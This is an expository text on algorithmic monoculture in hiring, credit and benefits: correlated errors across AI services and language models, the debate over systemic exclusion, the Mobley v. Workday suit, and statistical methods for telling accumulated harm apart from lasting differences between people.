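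Sharing a large pretrained model had less predictable effects. Bommasani and colleagues trained classifiers to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Classifiers built from scratch failed the same people more often than classifiers adapted from CLIP, a widely used image model. The team had expected the opposite. They suggest that CLIP's broader training kept the adapted classifiers from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. Their experiments support the idea that shared parts can cause shared failures, but not that they always do.

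In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined three years of results from commercial services, including those of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The services read emotions in faces, recognise spoken commands or judge whether a text is positive, and the study covered three services for each task. On all eleven datasets, all three services were wrong together more often than they would be if their errors were independent. The table gives four of the datasets, with the last two columns calculated from the published error rates.

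| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong | Expected if independent | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (speech) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 4.9 |
| FER+ (faces) | 16%, 32%, 32% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 4.1 |
| WAIMAI (text) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 22 |
| AMNIST (speech) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.2% | 0.001% | about 200 |

Improving individual services did little to reduce the number of cases that every service got wrong. When Amazon's service improved on the WAIMAI texts between 2020 and 2021, it corrected 78 texts that all three services had misjudged, but it also began to misjudge 78 others that its two rivals already got wrong. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues studied, only 10% of the corrections were in cases where both rivals failed, although such cases made up 27% of the errors that could have been corrected.

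These are counts of recordings, faces and texts, so they don't show how often one person suffers repeatedly. Some items are also harder than others. The more human labellers disagreed about a face, the more often all three services misread it, but the services also failed together on faces the labellers found easy. Toups and colleagues calculate that difficulty alone could explain the overlap only if about a quarter of all items were roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as the average. They couldn't test whether shared components caused the overlap, because the companies disclose too little about how they build their products.

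Replacing software with people would not necessarily help. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists' judgements overlapped more than those of two diagnostic models. However, the models' overlap varied with skin tone. The rate at which both models failed on the same photograph was 8.2 percentage points higher than expected from independent failures for the darkest skin, and 1.5 points lower for the lightest. The dermatologists' overlap didn't vary significantly with skin tone.

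### Different language models, similar rejections

An employer may not avoid monoculture just by choosing a different language model from its competitors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on a public set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Wrong answers overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. The most recent models in the paper's hiring tests date from 2024, so if the pattern has continued, the errors of today's stronger models overlap even more.

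Kim and colleagues then had 20 models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every employer used the same model, the figure would be 75%, because the same quarter would get all the interviews. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably poor candidates, so not all of these rejections were errors.

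A shared model also reduces the benefit of applying for more jobs. In a second simulation, each employer had one job to fill. When employers ranked applicants at random, those who sent thirty applications were about seven times as likely to find work as those who sent one. When all employers used the same model, they were only about twice as likely. Someone like Dana, with her forty applications, would gain much less from the additional ones if employers shared a model.

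Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, studied when in development models start to agree. They tested ten open models before and after post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Each model chose between two invented applicants for 760 vacancies, and the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date to signal race, sex and age. They counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. If the models' results were independent coin tosses, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. The actual share was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after.

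Most of the increase came from closer agreement about things like skills and qualifications, which is what employers want. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. Afterwards, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for the older group and 14.5% for the younger one. The applicants were synthetic and each faced a single rival, so these percentages are not estimates for a real labour market, but they show how a modest bias in each model can become a larger difference in who nearly all of them reject.

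### A more accurate model can lead to worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that monoculture doesn't always improve employers' decisions overall, so better hiring can't always justify the harm to the few people who lose out. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's recruiters. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

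Here is an invented example with one excellent candidate and two mediocre ones. Each firm's recruiters rank the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 25% and last 15%. The algorithm does better, with 65%, 22% and 13%.

If both firms use recruiters, the firm that goes first hires her 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the other firm's recruiters have a 72.5% chance of ranking her above the one other candidate left (60% plus half of 25%). The chance that either firm hires her is therefore 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.725, or 89%. If both firms use the algorithm, they work from the same ranking, so one of them hires her only if the algorithm puts her first or second, which happens 87% of the time.

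Each firm still has reason to use the algorithm. If its rival uses recruiters, switching to the algorithm raises its own chance of hiring her from 44.5% to 47.7%. If its rival uses the algorithm, going back to recruiters would lower its chance from 43.5% to 42.7%. So both firms adopt the algorithm, and each has a 43.5% chance of hiring her, one percentage point lower than when both used recruiters.

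Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, for any level of human accuracy, some algorithm has this effect if the rankings meet two fairly natural conditions. The loss is small in this example, and an algorithm that was nearly always right would remove it. Their result concerns the quality of the people hired, so it doesn't directly show how often one applicant is rejected.

### The argument from systemic exclusion

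The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman raised the moral objection to monoculture in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), and Creel has since developed it alone and with others. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, set out the argument in order to reject it. Drawing on their account and on the papers Creel wrote with Bommasani and Toups, its premises are roughly these:

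1. If employers screen résumés with different algorithms, someone who fails at one can still reach a human recruiter at another. If they all use the same algorithm, that person reaches no recruiter anywhere.
2. Losing every opportunity is much worse than losing one of several.
3. A cheap and workable alternative would reduce this exclusion instead of moving it to other people. Creel's preferred alternative is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening.
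4. People can reasonably reject a system that burdens them heavily when such an alternative exists. This principle comes from contractualism, a moral theory associated with T. M. Scanlon.

The conclusion is that excluded people have a legitimate complaint against the system as a whole, even if they don't belong to any disadvantaged group.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm doesn't leave more people without jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and firms fill every vacancy, ten people go without a job however the firms rank them. The top candidate can take only one job, so the other firms have to move down the list. With separate algorithms, someone whom every algorithm ranks second may still get no job, because each firm hires a different favourite. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that reaching a recruiter is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job.

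This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture increases the number of people without work. But cumulative harm also depends on whether the same ten people are without work every year.

Hedden and Raghavan find this version of the objection unconvincing too. They argue that a decent algorithm will take account of recent job performance and new credentials, so its rankings will change. Separate algorithms might also leave out the same people every year. If a variety of algorithms makes the market more accurate, the market's results should vary less from year to year, so joblessness could become more persistent.

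The weak point is recent job performance, because only people with jobs can demonstrate it. A candidate who misses out this year may have nothing new to show the same algorithm next year. Hedden and Raghavan call a related problem perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. A system that keeps choosing candidates who already look good may never produce evidence that it has underrated someone else. In their simulation of 200 rounds of hiring from a pool of 100 candidates, each firm always chose the candidate who looked best. Firms that started with separate information made better hires over the whole period than those that started with the same information.

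### When the number of places isn't fixed

The reply from Hedden and Raghavan depends on the number of jobs being roughly fixed and on nobody taking several at once. But one applicant can have several interviews. If 20 employers each interview 15 of the same 60 applicants, a shared ranking gives all 300 interviews to the same 15 people. This evens out only if employers return to the list after their first choices accept jobs elsewhere. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that employers competing for the same candidates may instead leave some posts unfilled.

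Hedden and Raghavan extend their argument to credit because, they say, lenders have a limited amount of money to lend. That may be right for a lender with a strict budget, but not for one that approves everybody above a cut-off score and raises more money when more people qualify. Suppose three such lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, all three will refuse 8 in every 1,000 creditworthy people. If they share a model and so make the same errors, all three will refuse 200. Hedden and Raghavan concede that fixed cut-offs would have this effect in hiring, but object that it requires extra jobs to exist. That objection is weaker for credit, because lenders can make extra loans much more easily than employers can create extra jobs.

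More loans aren't always better, however, because some borrowers who default would have been better off with a refusal. If each lender also wrongly approves 20% of the applicants who would default, then 20% of those applicants get loan offers when the lenders share a model, while 49% get an offer from at least one lender when three lenders use independent models.

The reply is weakest for benefits to which everyone who qualifies is legally entitled. If the agencies for food, health and housing benefits all use the same identity check, and it wrongly fails to match a claimant to her records, she could lose all three, and her loss wouldn't free a place for anybody else. The argument about fixed places still applies to a housing programme with a waiting list and a fixed number of homes. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture can exclude more people where one person's success doesn't use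 up a place, and give the example of film awards, where every jury could honour the same actor.

### Variety, lotteries and pooled judgements

In a 2024 paper, Shomik Jain, Creel and colleagues defended "algorithmic pluralism", the idea that people should have several routes to an opportunity so that no single assessment can block all of them. Buying software from different companies only partly achieves this. In the simulations by Kim and colleagues, doing so excluded far fewer applicants than if every organisation had used the same model, but many more than if decisions had been independent. Bone and colleagues suggest that regulators measure how strongly the biases of different firms are correlated, because no firm can see this from its own records.

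Randomisation reduces how often organisations that use the same model all reject the same person. Suppose ten employers use the same ranking of 100 applicants and each can interview 20. Without a lottery, the same 20 people get every interview. If each employer instead interviews the top ten and draws the other ten by lot from the next 40, each of those 40 has a 25% chance per employer. After ten employers, about 94% of them will have had at least one interview. The bottom 50 still get none, and the people ranked 11th to 20th lose some of the interviews they would otherwise have been guaranteed.

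Hedden and Raghavan question whether fairness requires this when some candidates are better qualified than others. They point out that even if the ideal chances for two candidates were 90% and 10%, choosing the better one would come closer to the ideal than tossing a coin. This is a fair objection to an equal lottery between unequal candidates, but it is weaker against a lottery among people whose scores are too close for the software to separate reliably. When the number of jobs is fixed, a lottery can't reduce the number of people who miss out, but over many rounds it can stop the same people from missing out every time.

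An ensemble combines several models into one, for example by averaging their scores. Hedden and Raghavan tested ensembles in a simulation with 1,000 candidates, in which each firm estimated the candidates' ability with some random error. Firms made the best hires when they all used the average of everyone's estimates. Firms that each used their own estimates did almost as well, and firms that all used one unaveraged estimate did worst. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a real ensemble may not be practical. It would need data and models that competing employers may not want to share.

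Averaging also can't remove a mistake that every model makes, such as misreading the gap in Dana's work history. An ensemble makes decisions more accurate and more consistent, so fewer good candidates should be rejected, but those who are may be rejected everywhere. Employers who want to protect individuals from repeated rejection might therefore need a lottery as well as an ensemble.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

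Derek Mobley's 2023 lawsuit over Workday's hiring software depends partly on whether many employers were in effect using the same system to judge applicants. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), he claims that the company's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. The court has yet to test that claim, or his account of more than 100 rejections, at trial.

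The rulings so far concern whether the case can proceed and who can take part, and none of them finds that the software discriminated. Bot Mutiny reports that in May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss some of the claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* explains that claims under California law could go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there.

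On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Rita Lin to disband the age group and to reject nationwide classes that it says could include millions of applicants. Both requests were pending when Bot Mutiny reported them two days later. Workday argues there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age group. It also says that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If that is true, two employers that both use Workday may not be using the same screening model.

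Even if every employer decides independently, an applicant with a 2% chance of an interview at each has a 13% chance of being rejected a hundred times in a row. Evidence of a shared cause would therefore have to come from the records of individual applications: which features were switched on, how they scored Mobley and similar applicants, and whether employers acted on those scores.

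## Telling accumulated harm apart from lasting differences between people

Suppose a lender's records show that people it refused last year are six times as likely to be refused this year as people it approved. Last year's refusals may have caused some of this year's, by leaving a mark on people's files or pushing them into costlier debt. Or the same people might have had poor chances this year whatever the lender decided last year. Correcting an earlier refusal could prevent later ones if it contributed to them, but otherwise it would fix only that one decision.

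### Cumulative disadvantage

The US National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) distinguishes episodic from cumulative discrimination. Episodic discrimination happens at a particular place and time, as when an employer rejects an applicant because of their race. Discrimination has cumulative effects when it also changes what happens later to that person or their children. Cumulative disadvantage is broader because the first loss can also come from something other than discrimination, such as a clerical error.

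The panel describes three ways that effects can accumulate. They can pass from one generation to the next, as when discrimination lowers parents' earnings and they can't afford to live near good schools. They can pass between stages within one domain, as when a biased performance review holds back someone's promotions and pay for years. They can also pass from one domain to another, such as from housing to employment. If a landlord wrongly refuses Dana a flat because of a background check, she may end up living where she can reach fewer jobs.

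A single incident of discrimination can have lasting effects even if the person never faces another. Feedback adds to the harm because one incident raises the chance of another. In one of the panel's examples, people who expect employers to turn them away see less reason to pay for training. Their skills fall behind, and employers take this as confirmation of their prejudice.

The panel called its own discussion speculative, because few studies had credibly measured an act of discrimination and then traced its effects over time. A widening gap between groups does not by itself show that discrimination is accumulating. Black pupils in American schools fall further behind white pupils as they get older, but the panel cites research suggesting that the gap widens in the summer, when schools are closed, so discrimination in the classroom may not be the cause.

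Sociologists also use the term for two processes that can produce much the same gap. In one, people who start with more gain more. If two workers earn $30,000 and $29,000 and both get 5% raises every year, the $1,000 gap grows to about $2,650 in twenty years without any further unfairness. In the other, a group pays a steady penalty. If two workers both start on $30,000 and one gets $130 less in raises every year because of her sex, she is $2,600 behind after twenty years. Ending the penalty after ten years would hold her gap at $1,300, but in the first case there is no penalty to end. *Do workers accumulate resources during continuous employment and lose them during unemployment* lists time spent in bad conditions and higher returns on larger initial resources as separate mechanisms.

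A process that generates inequality magnifies small differences and makes it hard for people who are behind to catch up, according to a review by the sociologists DiPrete and Eirich quoted in *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis* (Bask and Bask, 2015). In the model in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), two identical groups drift apart by chance, and members of whichever group is ahead get slightly better odds of high status. Even a minimal advantage of this kind can lead to a large and stable gap, so an evaluator who finds such a gap can't assume that the groups were different to begin with.

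### State dependence and heterogeneity

*Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) distinguishes two reasons why people who have been through something, such as unemployment, are more likely to go through it again. Under state dependence, the experience itself changes their later chances. Under heterogeneity, people differ in lasting, unmeasured ways, and the earlier experience is only a sign of those differences. Economists disagreed about which applied to unemployment. Phelps argued that keeping people in work for a while lowers unemployment in the long run because they gain work experience. Cripps and Tarling assumed that some people are more prone to unemployment, in which case short-term policies have no lasting effect.

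Two invented worlds show how hard it can be to tell accumulated harm apart from lasting differences between people. In world A, a third of people face a 60% chance of denial in every round and the rest face none. In world B, people are all alike. The lender denies 20% of them in round one, and after that a person's chance of denial is 60% if they were denied in the previous round and 10% if they were accepted.

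In both worlds, 20% of people are denied in round one, and 60% of those are denied again in round two. Among people accepted in round one, 10% are denied in round two. In world B, this follows directly from the setup. In world A, it happens because one in six of the accepted people belongs to the high-risk third and was accepted by chance. The two worlds therefore produce identical data over two rounds, with an intraclass correlation of 0.5 in each, but a third round distinguishes them.

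| First two decisions | People per 1,000 | Chance of denial in round three, world A | Chance of denial in round three, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied, denied | 120 | 60% | 60% |
| Denied, accepted | 80 | 60% | 10% |
| Accepted, denied | 80 | 60% | 60% |
| Accepted, accepted | 720 | 4.4% | 10% |

The 80 people who were denied and then accepted are the most informative. In world A, their denial identified them as high-risk, and the acceptance did not change that. In world B, the acceptance removed the effect of the earlier denial. An auditor who tracked only the overall denial rate would see 20% in every round of both worlds.

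The worlds need different remedies. Reversing a denial in world B prevents about one further denial in the long run, because it lowers the person's chance of denial by 50 percentage points in the next round, 25 in the round after and so on. Reversing a denial in world A prevents no further denials. Over twenty rounds, everyone in world B can expect four denials, while the high-risk third in world A can expect twelve each and the others none.

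A third round is enough here only because the auditor is choosing between these two worlds. In another world, C, people go through bad spells, such as periods without work, and a fifth of people are in a spell at any time. The lender denies everyone in a spell and nobody else. From one round to the next, 60% of people in a spell stay in it, and 10% of the others enter one. World C produces exactly the same records as world B, however many rounds the auditor collects, but no denial in world C affects anyone.

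Heckman uses urns of coloured balls to separate such cases. Each person draws a ball in each round, and a red ball means that the event happens. People's urns may be identical or differ permanently, as in world A. Drawing a red ball may add more red balls to the urn, which is state dependence. Alternatively, the contents may change at random regardless of what the person draws, as in world C, so that old draws gradually lose their value as evidence. He argues that panel data, meaning repeated records of the same people, can distinguish these models, but the analyst still has to make assumptions that limit how people's unmeasured circumstances change.

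Even an analyst who assumes that those circumstances never change cannot always tell the two explanations apart. If everyone's urn starts with one red ball, representing an error, and nineteen black balls, and each draw adds another ball of the same colour, the histories follow the same distribution as those of people with permanently different error rates drawn from a beta distribution. This holds for any number of draws. The average error rate is 5% and the correlation is just under 0.05, which nearly matches the weakly clustered row in the earlier table of error counts. That row could therefore describe people who have always differed, or people who started out identical but became more likely to experience errors after each one.

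Regression can also create state dependence where none exists. A simple version of Heckman's model is

d_it = φ_i + δ·d_i,t−1 + u_it

where d_it is 1 if person i gets a denial in round t, φ_i is that person's own baseline, δ is the effect of a denial in the previous round, and u_it is chance. If an analyst pools everyone in world A and fits a single baseline, the estimate of δ is 50 percentage points, although the true effect is zero. Fitting a baseline for each person removes this bias when histories are long. With only three rounds, it overcorrects so badly that a denial in world A would appear to lower the chance of another by 50 points. Heckman found that methods which handled heterogeneity poorly greatly overstated how much past work affected married women's current employment. *Teenage Unemployment* (1979) applied his methods to young men, to find out whether early joblessness does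 lasting harm or only identifies those who would have struggled anyway.

### Designs that isolate an earlier decision

The most reliable way to tell accumulated harm from lasting differences is to compare people who received different earlier decisions for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as scoring just above or just below a cut-off. Suppose a lender refuses most applicants who score below 600, though staff sometimes override the cut-off. In the following year, other lenders refuse 50% of the people who scored just below 600 and 40% of those who scored just above it. If the first lender's own refusal rate was 80 percentage points higher just below the cut-off than just above it, a refusal raised the chance of a later one by 10/0.8, or 12.5 percentage points.

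This assumes that people just above and just below the line are otherwise alike. They may not be if applicants know the line and the better organised ones pay off a credit card to get over it. The comparison also doesn't isolate one lender's decision if other lenders use the same score and line, because people just below it then get several refusals at once. The result applies only to people near 600. A refusal might do more harm to someone who scored 450, or less if they would have defaulted on the loan.

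A less strict version of this design compares winners with people who narrowly lost. For example, *And the award goes to…the Matthew Effect* compares award winners with finalists. Because both groups were shortlisted, they are more alike than winners and losers in general. But the judges presumably had some reason for their choice, and that reason might also have affected the winners' later careers.

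When an agency assigns cases to staff at random, differences in strictness can be used, like a cut-off, to separate the effect of a decision from existing differences between people. Suppose a strict caseworker denies 40% of benefit claims and a lenient one denies 20%, and that within a year 12% of the strict caseworker's claimants have lost their homes, compared with 10% of the lenient one's. Because claimants were assigned at random, the 2-point difference in lost homes should come from the 20-point difference in denials. Each additional denial would then have raised the chance of losing a home by 2/20, or 10 percentage points, among claimants whose result depended on which caseworker they got.

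The calculation assumes that the caseworkers affect claimants' housing only through denials. If the strict caseworker also takes longer to pay the claims she approves, delay accounts for some of the lost homes. The calculation also assumes that she would deny everyone her lenient colleague would deny. If she is harder on missing paperwork but easier on the self-employed, the ratio may not describe the effect on any real group of claimants. If claimants keep the same caseworker at every renewal, the comparison reflects years of strict decisions, and dividing by the difference in first-year denials exaggerates the effect of a single denial.

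Automation can remove this source of evidence. When one program decides every claim by the same rule, no claimant gets a more lenient decision-maker by luck. Researchers would have to look for other variation, such as a software update that reached some offices before others.

An experiment creates the variation deliberately. In the Moving to Opportunity trials, which the National Research Council panel describes, researchers randomly chose some volunteer families in public housing to get help moving to low-poverty neighbourhoods, then tracked the families' jobs and health. The lotteries for borderline applicants discussed in the previous section would create such variation as a by-product, and an employer could compare the later results of winners and losers.

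Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but people may later drop out. If those who suffer most from a refusal stop answering surveys, the measured harm will be too small. Participants can also affect each other. Lottery losers may do badly next year partly because the winners, with a year's experience, are competing with them for the same jobs. Giving everyone a place would then help less than the trial suggests. Researchers also can't ethically deny food benefits at random to people who qualify for them.

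### When a result of one decision is a cause of the next

Without a cut-off or random assignment, analysts usually adjust for factors that make some people more likely to be denied. With repeated decisions, this adjustment can badly bias the estimate, because a factor such as a credit score may be both a result of the first decision and a cause of the second.

Suppose a coin toss decides the first loan applications of 1,000 borrowers, and half are denied. Afterwards, 60% of the denied borrowers have a low credit score, compared with 20% of the approved borrowers. A second lender then denies 75% of low scorers and 25% of high scorers. Among the borrowers the second lender approves, 40% of low scorers and 10% of high scorers are behind on their rent by the end of the year. Among those it denies, the rates are 50% and 20%. How much harm do two denials do, compared with two approvals?

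| Method | Behind on rent after two denials | Behind on rent after two approvals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare everyone | 44.5% | 12.3% | 32 points |
| Compare people with the same score: low | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Compare people with the same score: high | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Weight by the chance of the second decision | 38% | 16% | 22 points |

The right answer is 22 points. Comparing everyone overstates the harm because the second lender mostly denies people who were already more likely to fall behind. Comparing only people with the same score corrects this but leaves out the harm the first denial caused by lowering the score.

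A marginal structural model avoids both errors by weighting. Each borrower counts as one divided by the probability of the decision they actually got, given their history up to then. A low scorer whom the second lender approved had a 25% chance of approval and so counts as four people. In the weighted data, a low score no longer makes a second denial likelier, but the effect of the first denial on the score remains. (Normally the analyst would have to weight the first decision as well. Here a coin toss took care of it.)

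The method requires data on everything that influenced both the decisions and the outcome. Such data is hard to get when a human official decides, because the official may react to a claimant's manner or to an unrecorded remark. It is more plausible for software, provided that the vendor discloses the inputs. But the method also requires that every kind of person had some chance of each decision, and software often violates this. If a program denies everyone who scores below 600, there are no approved low scorers to compare with the denied ones. Cut-off comparisons work well in that situation, but only for people near the cut-off.

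### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

Adjusting for the credit score hid part of the harm in the rent example, and similar adjustments hide harm in audits for discrimination. The National Research Council panel points out that studies of wages routinely control for education. Controlling for education makes sense when testing whether employers discriminate now, but it leaves out any wages people lose because discrimination at school left them with less education.

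Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, provide definitions that keep both parts in view. Direct discrimination occurs when a decider treats members of two groups differently although everything else the decider sees about them is the same. Systemic discrimination is the part of a gap that arises because direct discrimination elsewhere changed what the decider sees, or changed the people themselves. Total discrimination is the whole gap between members of the two groups who had equal qualifications at a chosen starting point:

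total discrimination = average direct discrimination + systemic discrimination

Suppose everyone in groups A and B was equally creditworthy when they first borrowed, but an earlier lender's bias left wrongful default marks on 10% of files in A and 30% in B. A new lender approves 90% of applicants with clean files from either group. It approves 50% of marked applicants from A and 40% from B. Overall it approves 86% of A and 75% of B, so total discrimination is 11 percentage points.

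An auditor who compares people with the same file finds no gap among clean files and a ten-point gap among marked ones. Averaged over A's mix of files, that is one point of direct discrimination, which leaves ten points as systemic. Averaged over B's mix, three points are direct and eight are systemic. Bohren and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the calculation can change the split, and suggest averaging the two versions as one option. In every version, an audit that controls for the file misses most of the gap. If the lender treated marked files from both groups alike, the audit would find no discrimination, and B would still be eight or ten points behind.

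The result also depends on the starting point the researcher chooses. In an invented example from the paper, three economists study whether doctors recommend cancer screening equally to Black and white patients, and each correctly answers a different question. The first compares patients with identical notes from a nurse and finds slight discrimination against white patients. The second compares patients who gave the nurse identical histories and finds slight discrimination against Black patients, because nurses recorded white patients' histories in more serious language. The third compares patients with the same underlying cancer status and finds a much larger gap against Black patients, who were less likely to know their family history.

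Courts have sometimes looked beyond whether people with identical files are treated alike. In an earlier version of the paper, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) discuss *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for internal transfers. The rule treated Black and white employees with the same schooling alike, but a diploma had no bearing on their ability to do the jobs, and discrimination in secondary education had affected who held one.

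To measure the systemic part, Bohren and colleagues propose an iterated audit, which extends the usual experiment with fictitious applicants to more than one stage. Their test with recommendation letters used three sets of applications: male names with letters written for men, female names with those same letters, and female names with letters written for women. Comparing the first two sets isolates direct discrimination by hiring managers, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of the letters.

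When the earlier stage is a job, researchers can instead measure bias in first-round hiring and how much experience helps in the second round, then combine the two. This requires estimates of how many jobs people can apply for and how often a callback leads to a job. In their hiring experiment, about half of the second-round discrimination was systemic. The systemic part was smaller where there were very few or very many openings. Similarly, the gap between Dwork and Ilvento's two students widened and then closed as they applied to more colleges.

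Systemic discrimination can distort the information lenders have about people or reduce people's ability to repay, and the remedies differ. If earlier bias left false default marks on people's records, a later lender who knows about the bias can give those marks less weight. But if an earlier lender's refusals pushed people into expensive debt that left them less able to repay, a score that reflects this is accurate. The score can be calibrated within both groups and still pass on the whole effect of the earlier discrimination. The later lender then has no error to correct, so any remedy has to address the earlier refusals or the debt they caused.

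Like error-rate parity, these measures all compare group averages, so they can miss harm that falls repeatedly on the same individuals. Finding that harm requires comparing similar people whom earlier deciders treated differently. For example, an evaluator could compare claimants who wrongly failed an identity check with similar claimants whose files the check happened to read correctly.

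## Evidence that disadvantage accumulates in institutions and automated systems

Few studies compare similar people who received different earlier decisions, and most of those concern decisions made by people, such as grant panels, bail judges and employers. The evidence on automated systems comes mainly from courts, inquiries and regulators, which have documented how software led to fraud accusations, debts and searches, but seldom with a comparison group. These cases are therefore less useful than the studies of human decisions for measuring how much an early decision matters, though they show more clearly how one decision led to the next.

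### Small biases in promotion

The best-known demonstration that small biases add up is a simulation in *Male-Female Differences* (Martell, Lane and Emrich, 1996) of a company with eight levels and equal numbers of men and women. Men and women differed only in a small bonus added to men's performance scores. In each cycle, 15% of employees left at random and the highest scorers from the level below replaced them. Once all the original employees had left, women held 35% of the top jobs if sex explained 1% of the variance in scores, and 29% if it explained 5%.

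*Why so Few, Still?* describes the smaller bias as a 1% downgrade of women's evaluations, but a bias that accounts for 1% of the variance is larger than that. It puts women's average score a fifth of a standard deviation below men's, so the average woman outscores 42% of men instead of 50%. Some of the imbalance also comes from the scarcity of top jobs rather than from repetition. With the same gap, a single competition that picked the top 2% of scorers would choose only 38% women.

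Repetition matters more when each rating is made independently. If a company adds up n ratings, the bias in the total grows in proportion to n, while the spread due to luck grows only with √n. If women's ratings average a fifth of a standard deviation below men's, the gap in totals after 25 ratings is one standard deviation, and the average woman's total is higher than only 16% of men's. The gap grows much less if the spread in ratings mostly reflects lasting differences in ability rather than luck, as assumed here.

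*Insidious Nonetheless* (Du, Nordell and Joseph, 2021) presents a model in which bias enters through many small events. Employees work on projects that succeed half the time, whatever their sex, but men get about 3% more credit for a success and lose less for a failure. Women also get fewer "stretch" projects, which count three times as much as ordinary ones. In the model, frequent small biases did more to keep women out of senior levels than rare large ones. The women who reached the top had completed more successful projects than the men at the same level.

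Later work shows how much these results depend on the assumptions. Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, replicated the 1996 simulation and found that the male advantage takes decades of typical promotion cycles to develop. It also requires a constant gap in average ratings and a low, steady rate of random departures. When departures depended more on performance, the bias had less effect.

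In *Simulating Gender Stratification*, Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich (2007) tried to reproduce a target of 17% women in upper management. A 5% bias alone left the share above 17%. Adding a division between "line" jobs, which lead to the top, and "staff" jobs, which mostly don't, reduced women to 5% of chief executives in large companies. But random one-year delays in women's careers added little to the effect of the bias, possibly because the few exceptional women who rise that far can make up a lost year.

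These simulations are not evidence about any real company. In one employer's records, women received higher performance ratings than men on average but were 14% less likely to be promoted, so bias in the ratings can't fully explain the promotion gap. *Gender differences in performance and development potential and resulting impacts on promotions* (Kordsmeyer et al., 2026) examines appraisals at a multinational and concludes that gender biases there were small but persistent.

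Differences that sound small can also be large. Kang (2024), in *Little Things Matter a Lot*, imagines a law firm that decides every month for eight years whether to keep each associate. A white associate has a 99% chance of being kept each month and an Asian associate 98%, so their chances of lasting all 96 months are 38.1% and 14.4%. The monthly gap, which Kang presents as a 1% difference, doubles the risk of dismissal from 1% to 2%.

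### Research grants

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) provides some of the clearest causal evidence that one decision affects later ones. It examines a Dutch research grant programme for recent PhDs in which every applicant above a cut-off score, and nobody below it, received a grant. The study compares the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers, whose review scores were nearly identical.

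| | Narrowly lost | Narrowly won |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners also received about €180,000 more in later funding, not counting the €250,000 from the first grant. Their publications and citations did not jump at the cut-off, so higher measured output doesn't seem to explain their later success. The first grant may have impressed reviewers, or the money may have given winners time to write better proposals.

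Part of the gap arose because the losers applied less often for mid-career grants. If they had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate of 25%, about 15% of them would have won one. On that calculation, their lower application rate accounts for 5 of the gap's 16 percentage points. Using the winners' higher success rate instead gives 8 points. Both figures are rough because the losers who chose to apply again may not have been typical.

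The effect was much smaller across fourteen programmes run by six funders in Europe and Canada. Near the funding line, 20% of early winners and 18% of early losers won a later grant, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of these programmes had no strict cut-off, so the comparison is less reliable than the Dutch one. In a broader statistical model covering nearly 110,000 applications, funded researchers were more likely to apply again, but there was no sign that reviewers scored them higher.

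The same data help explain why scientists who narrowly miss an early grant appear to do more influential work later than those who narrowly win one. Among those who applied again, the early losers had more highly cited papers, but among all the narrow winners and losers there was no clear difference. The losers who gave up probably had weaker records. An evaluator who follows only returning applicants could likewise wrongly conclude that rejection is good for people.

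### From arrest to sentence

A criminal case passes through several decisions, including whether to hold the defendant before trial, what plea to offer and what sentence to impose. In *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) used the chance assignment of cases to strict or lenient bail judges in Philadelphia and Miami to estimate these effects. For defendants whose release depended on which judge they got, detention raised the chance of conviction by about 14 percentage points, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty. It also lowered their chance of having a formal job three to four years later by about 9 points, but had no net effect on future crime.

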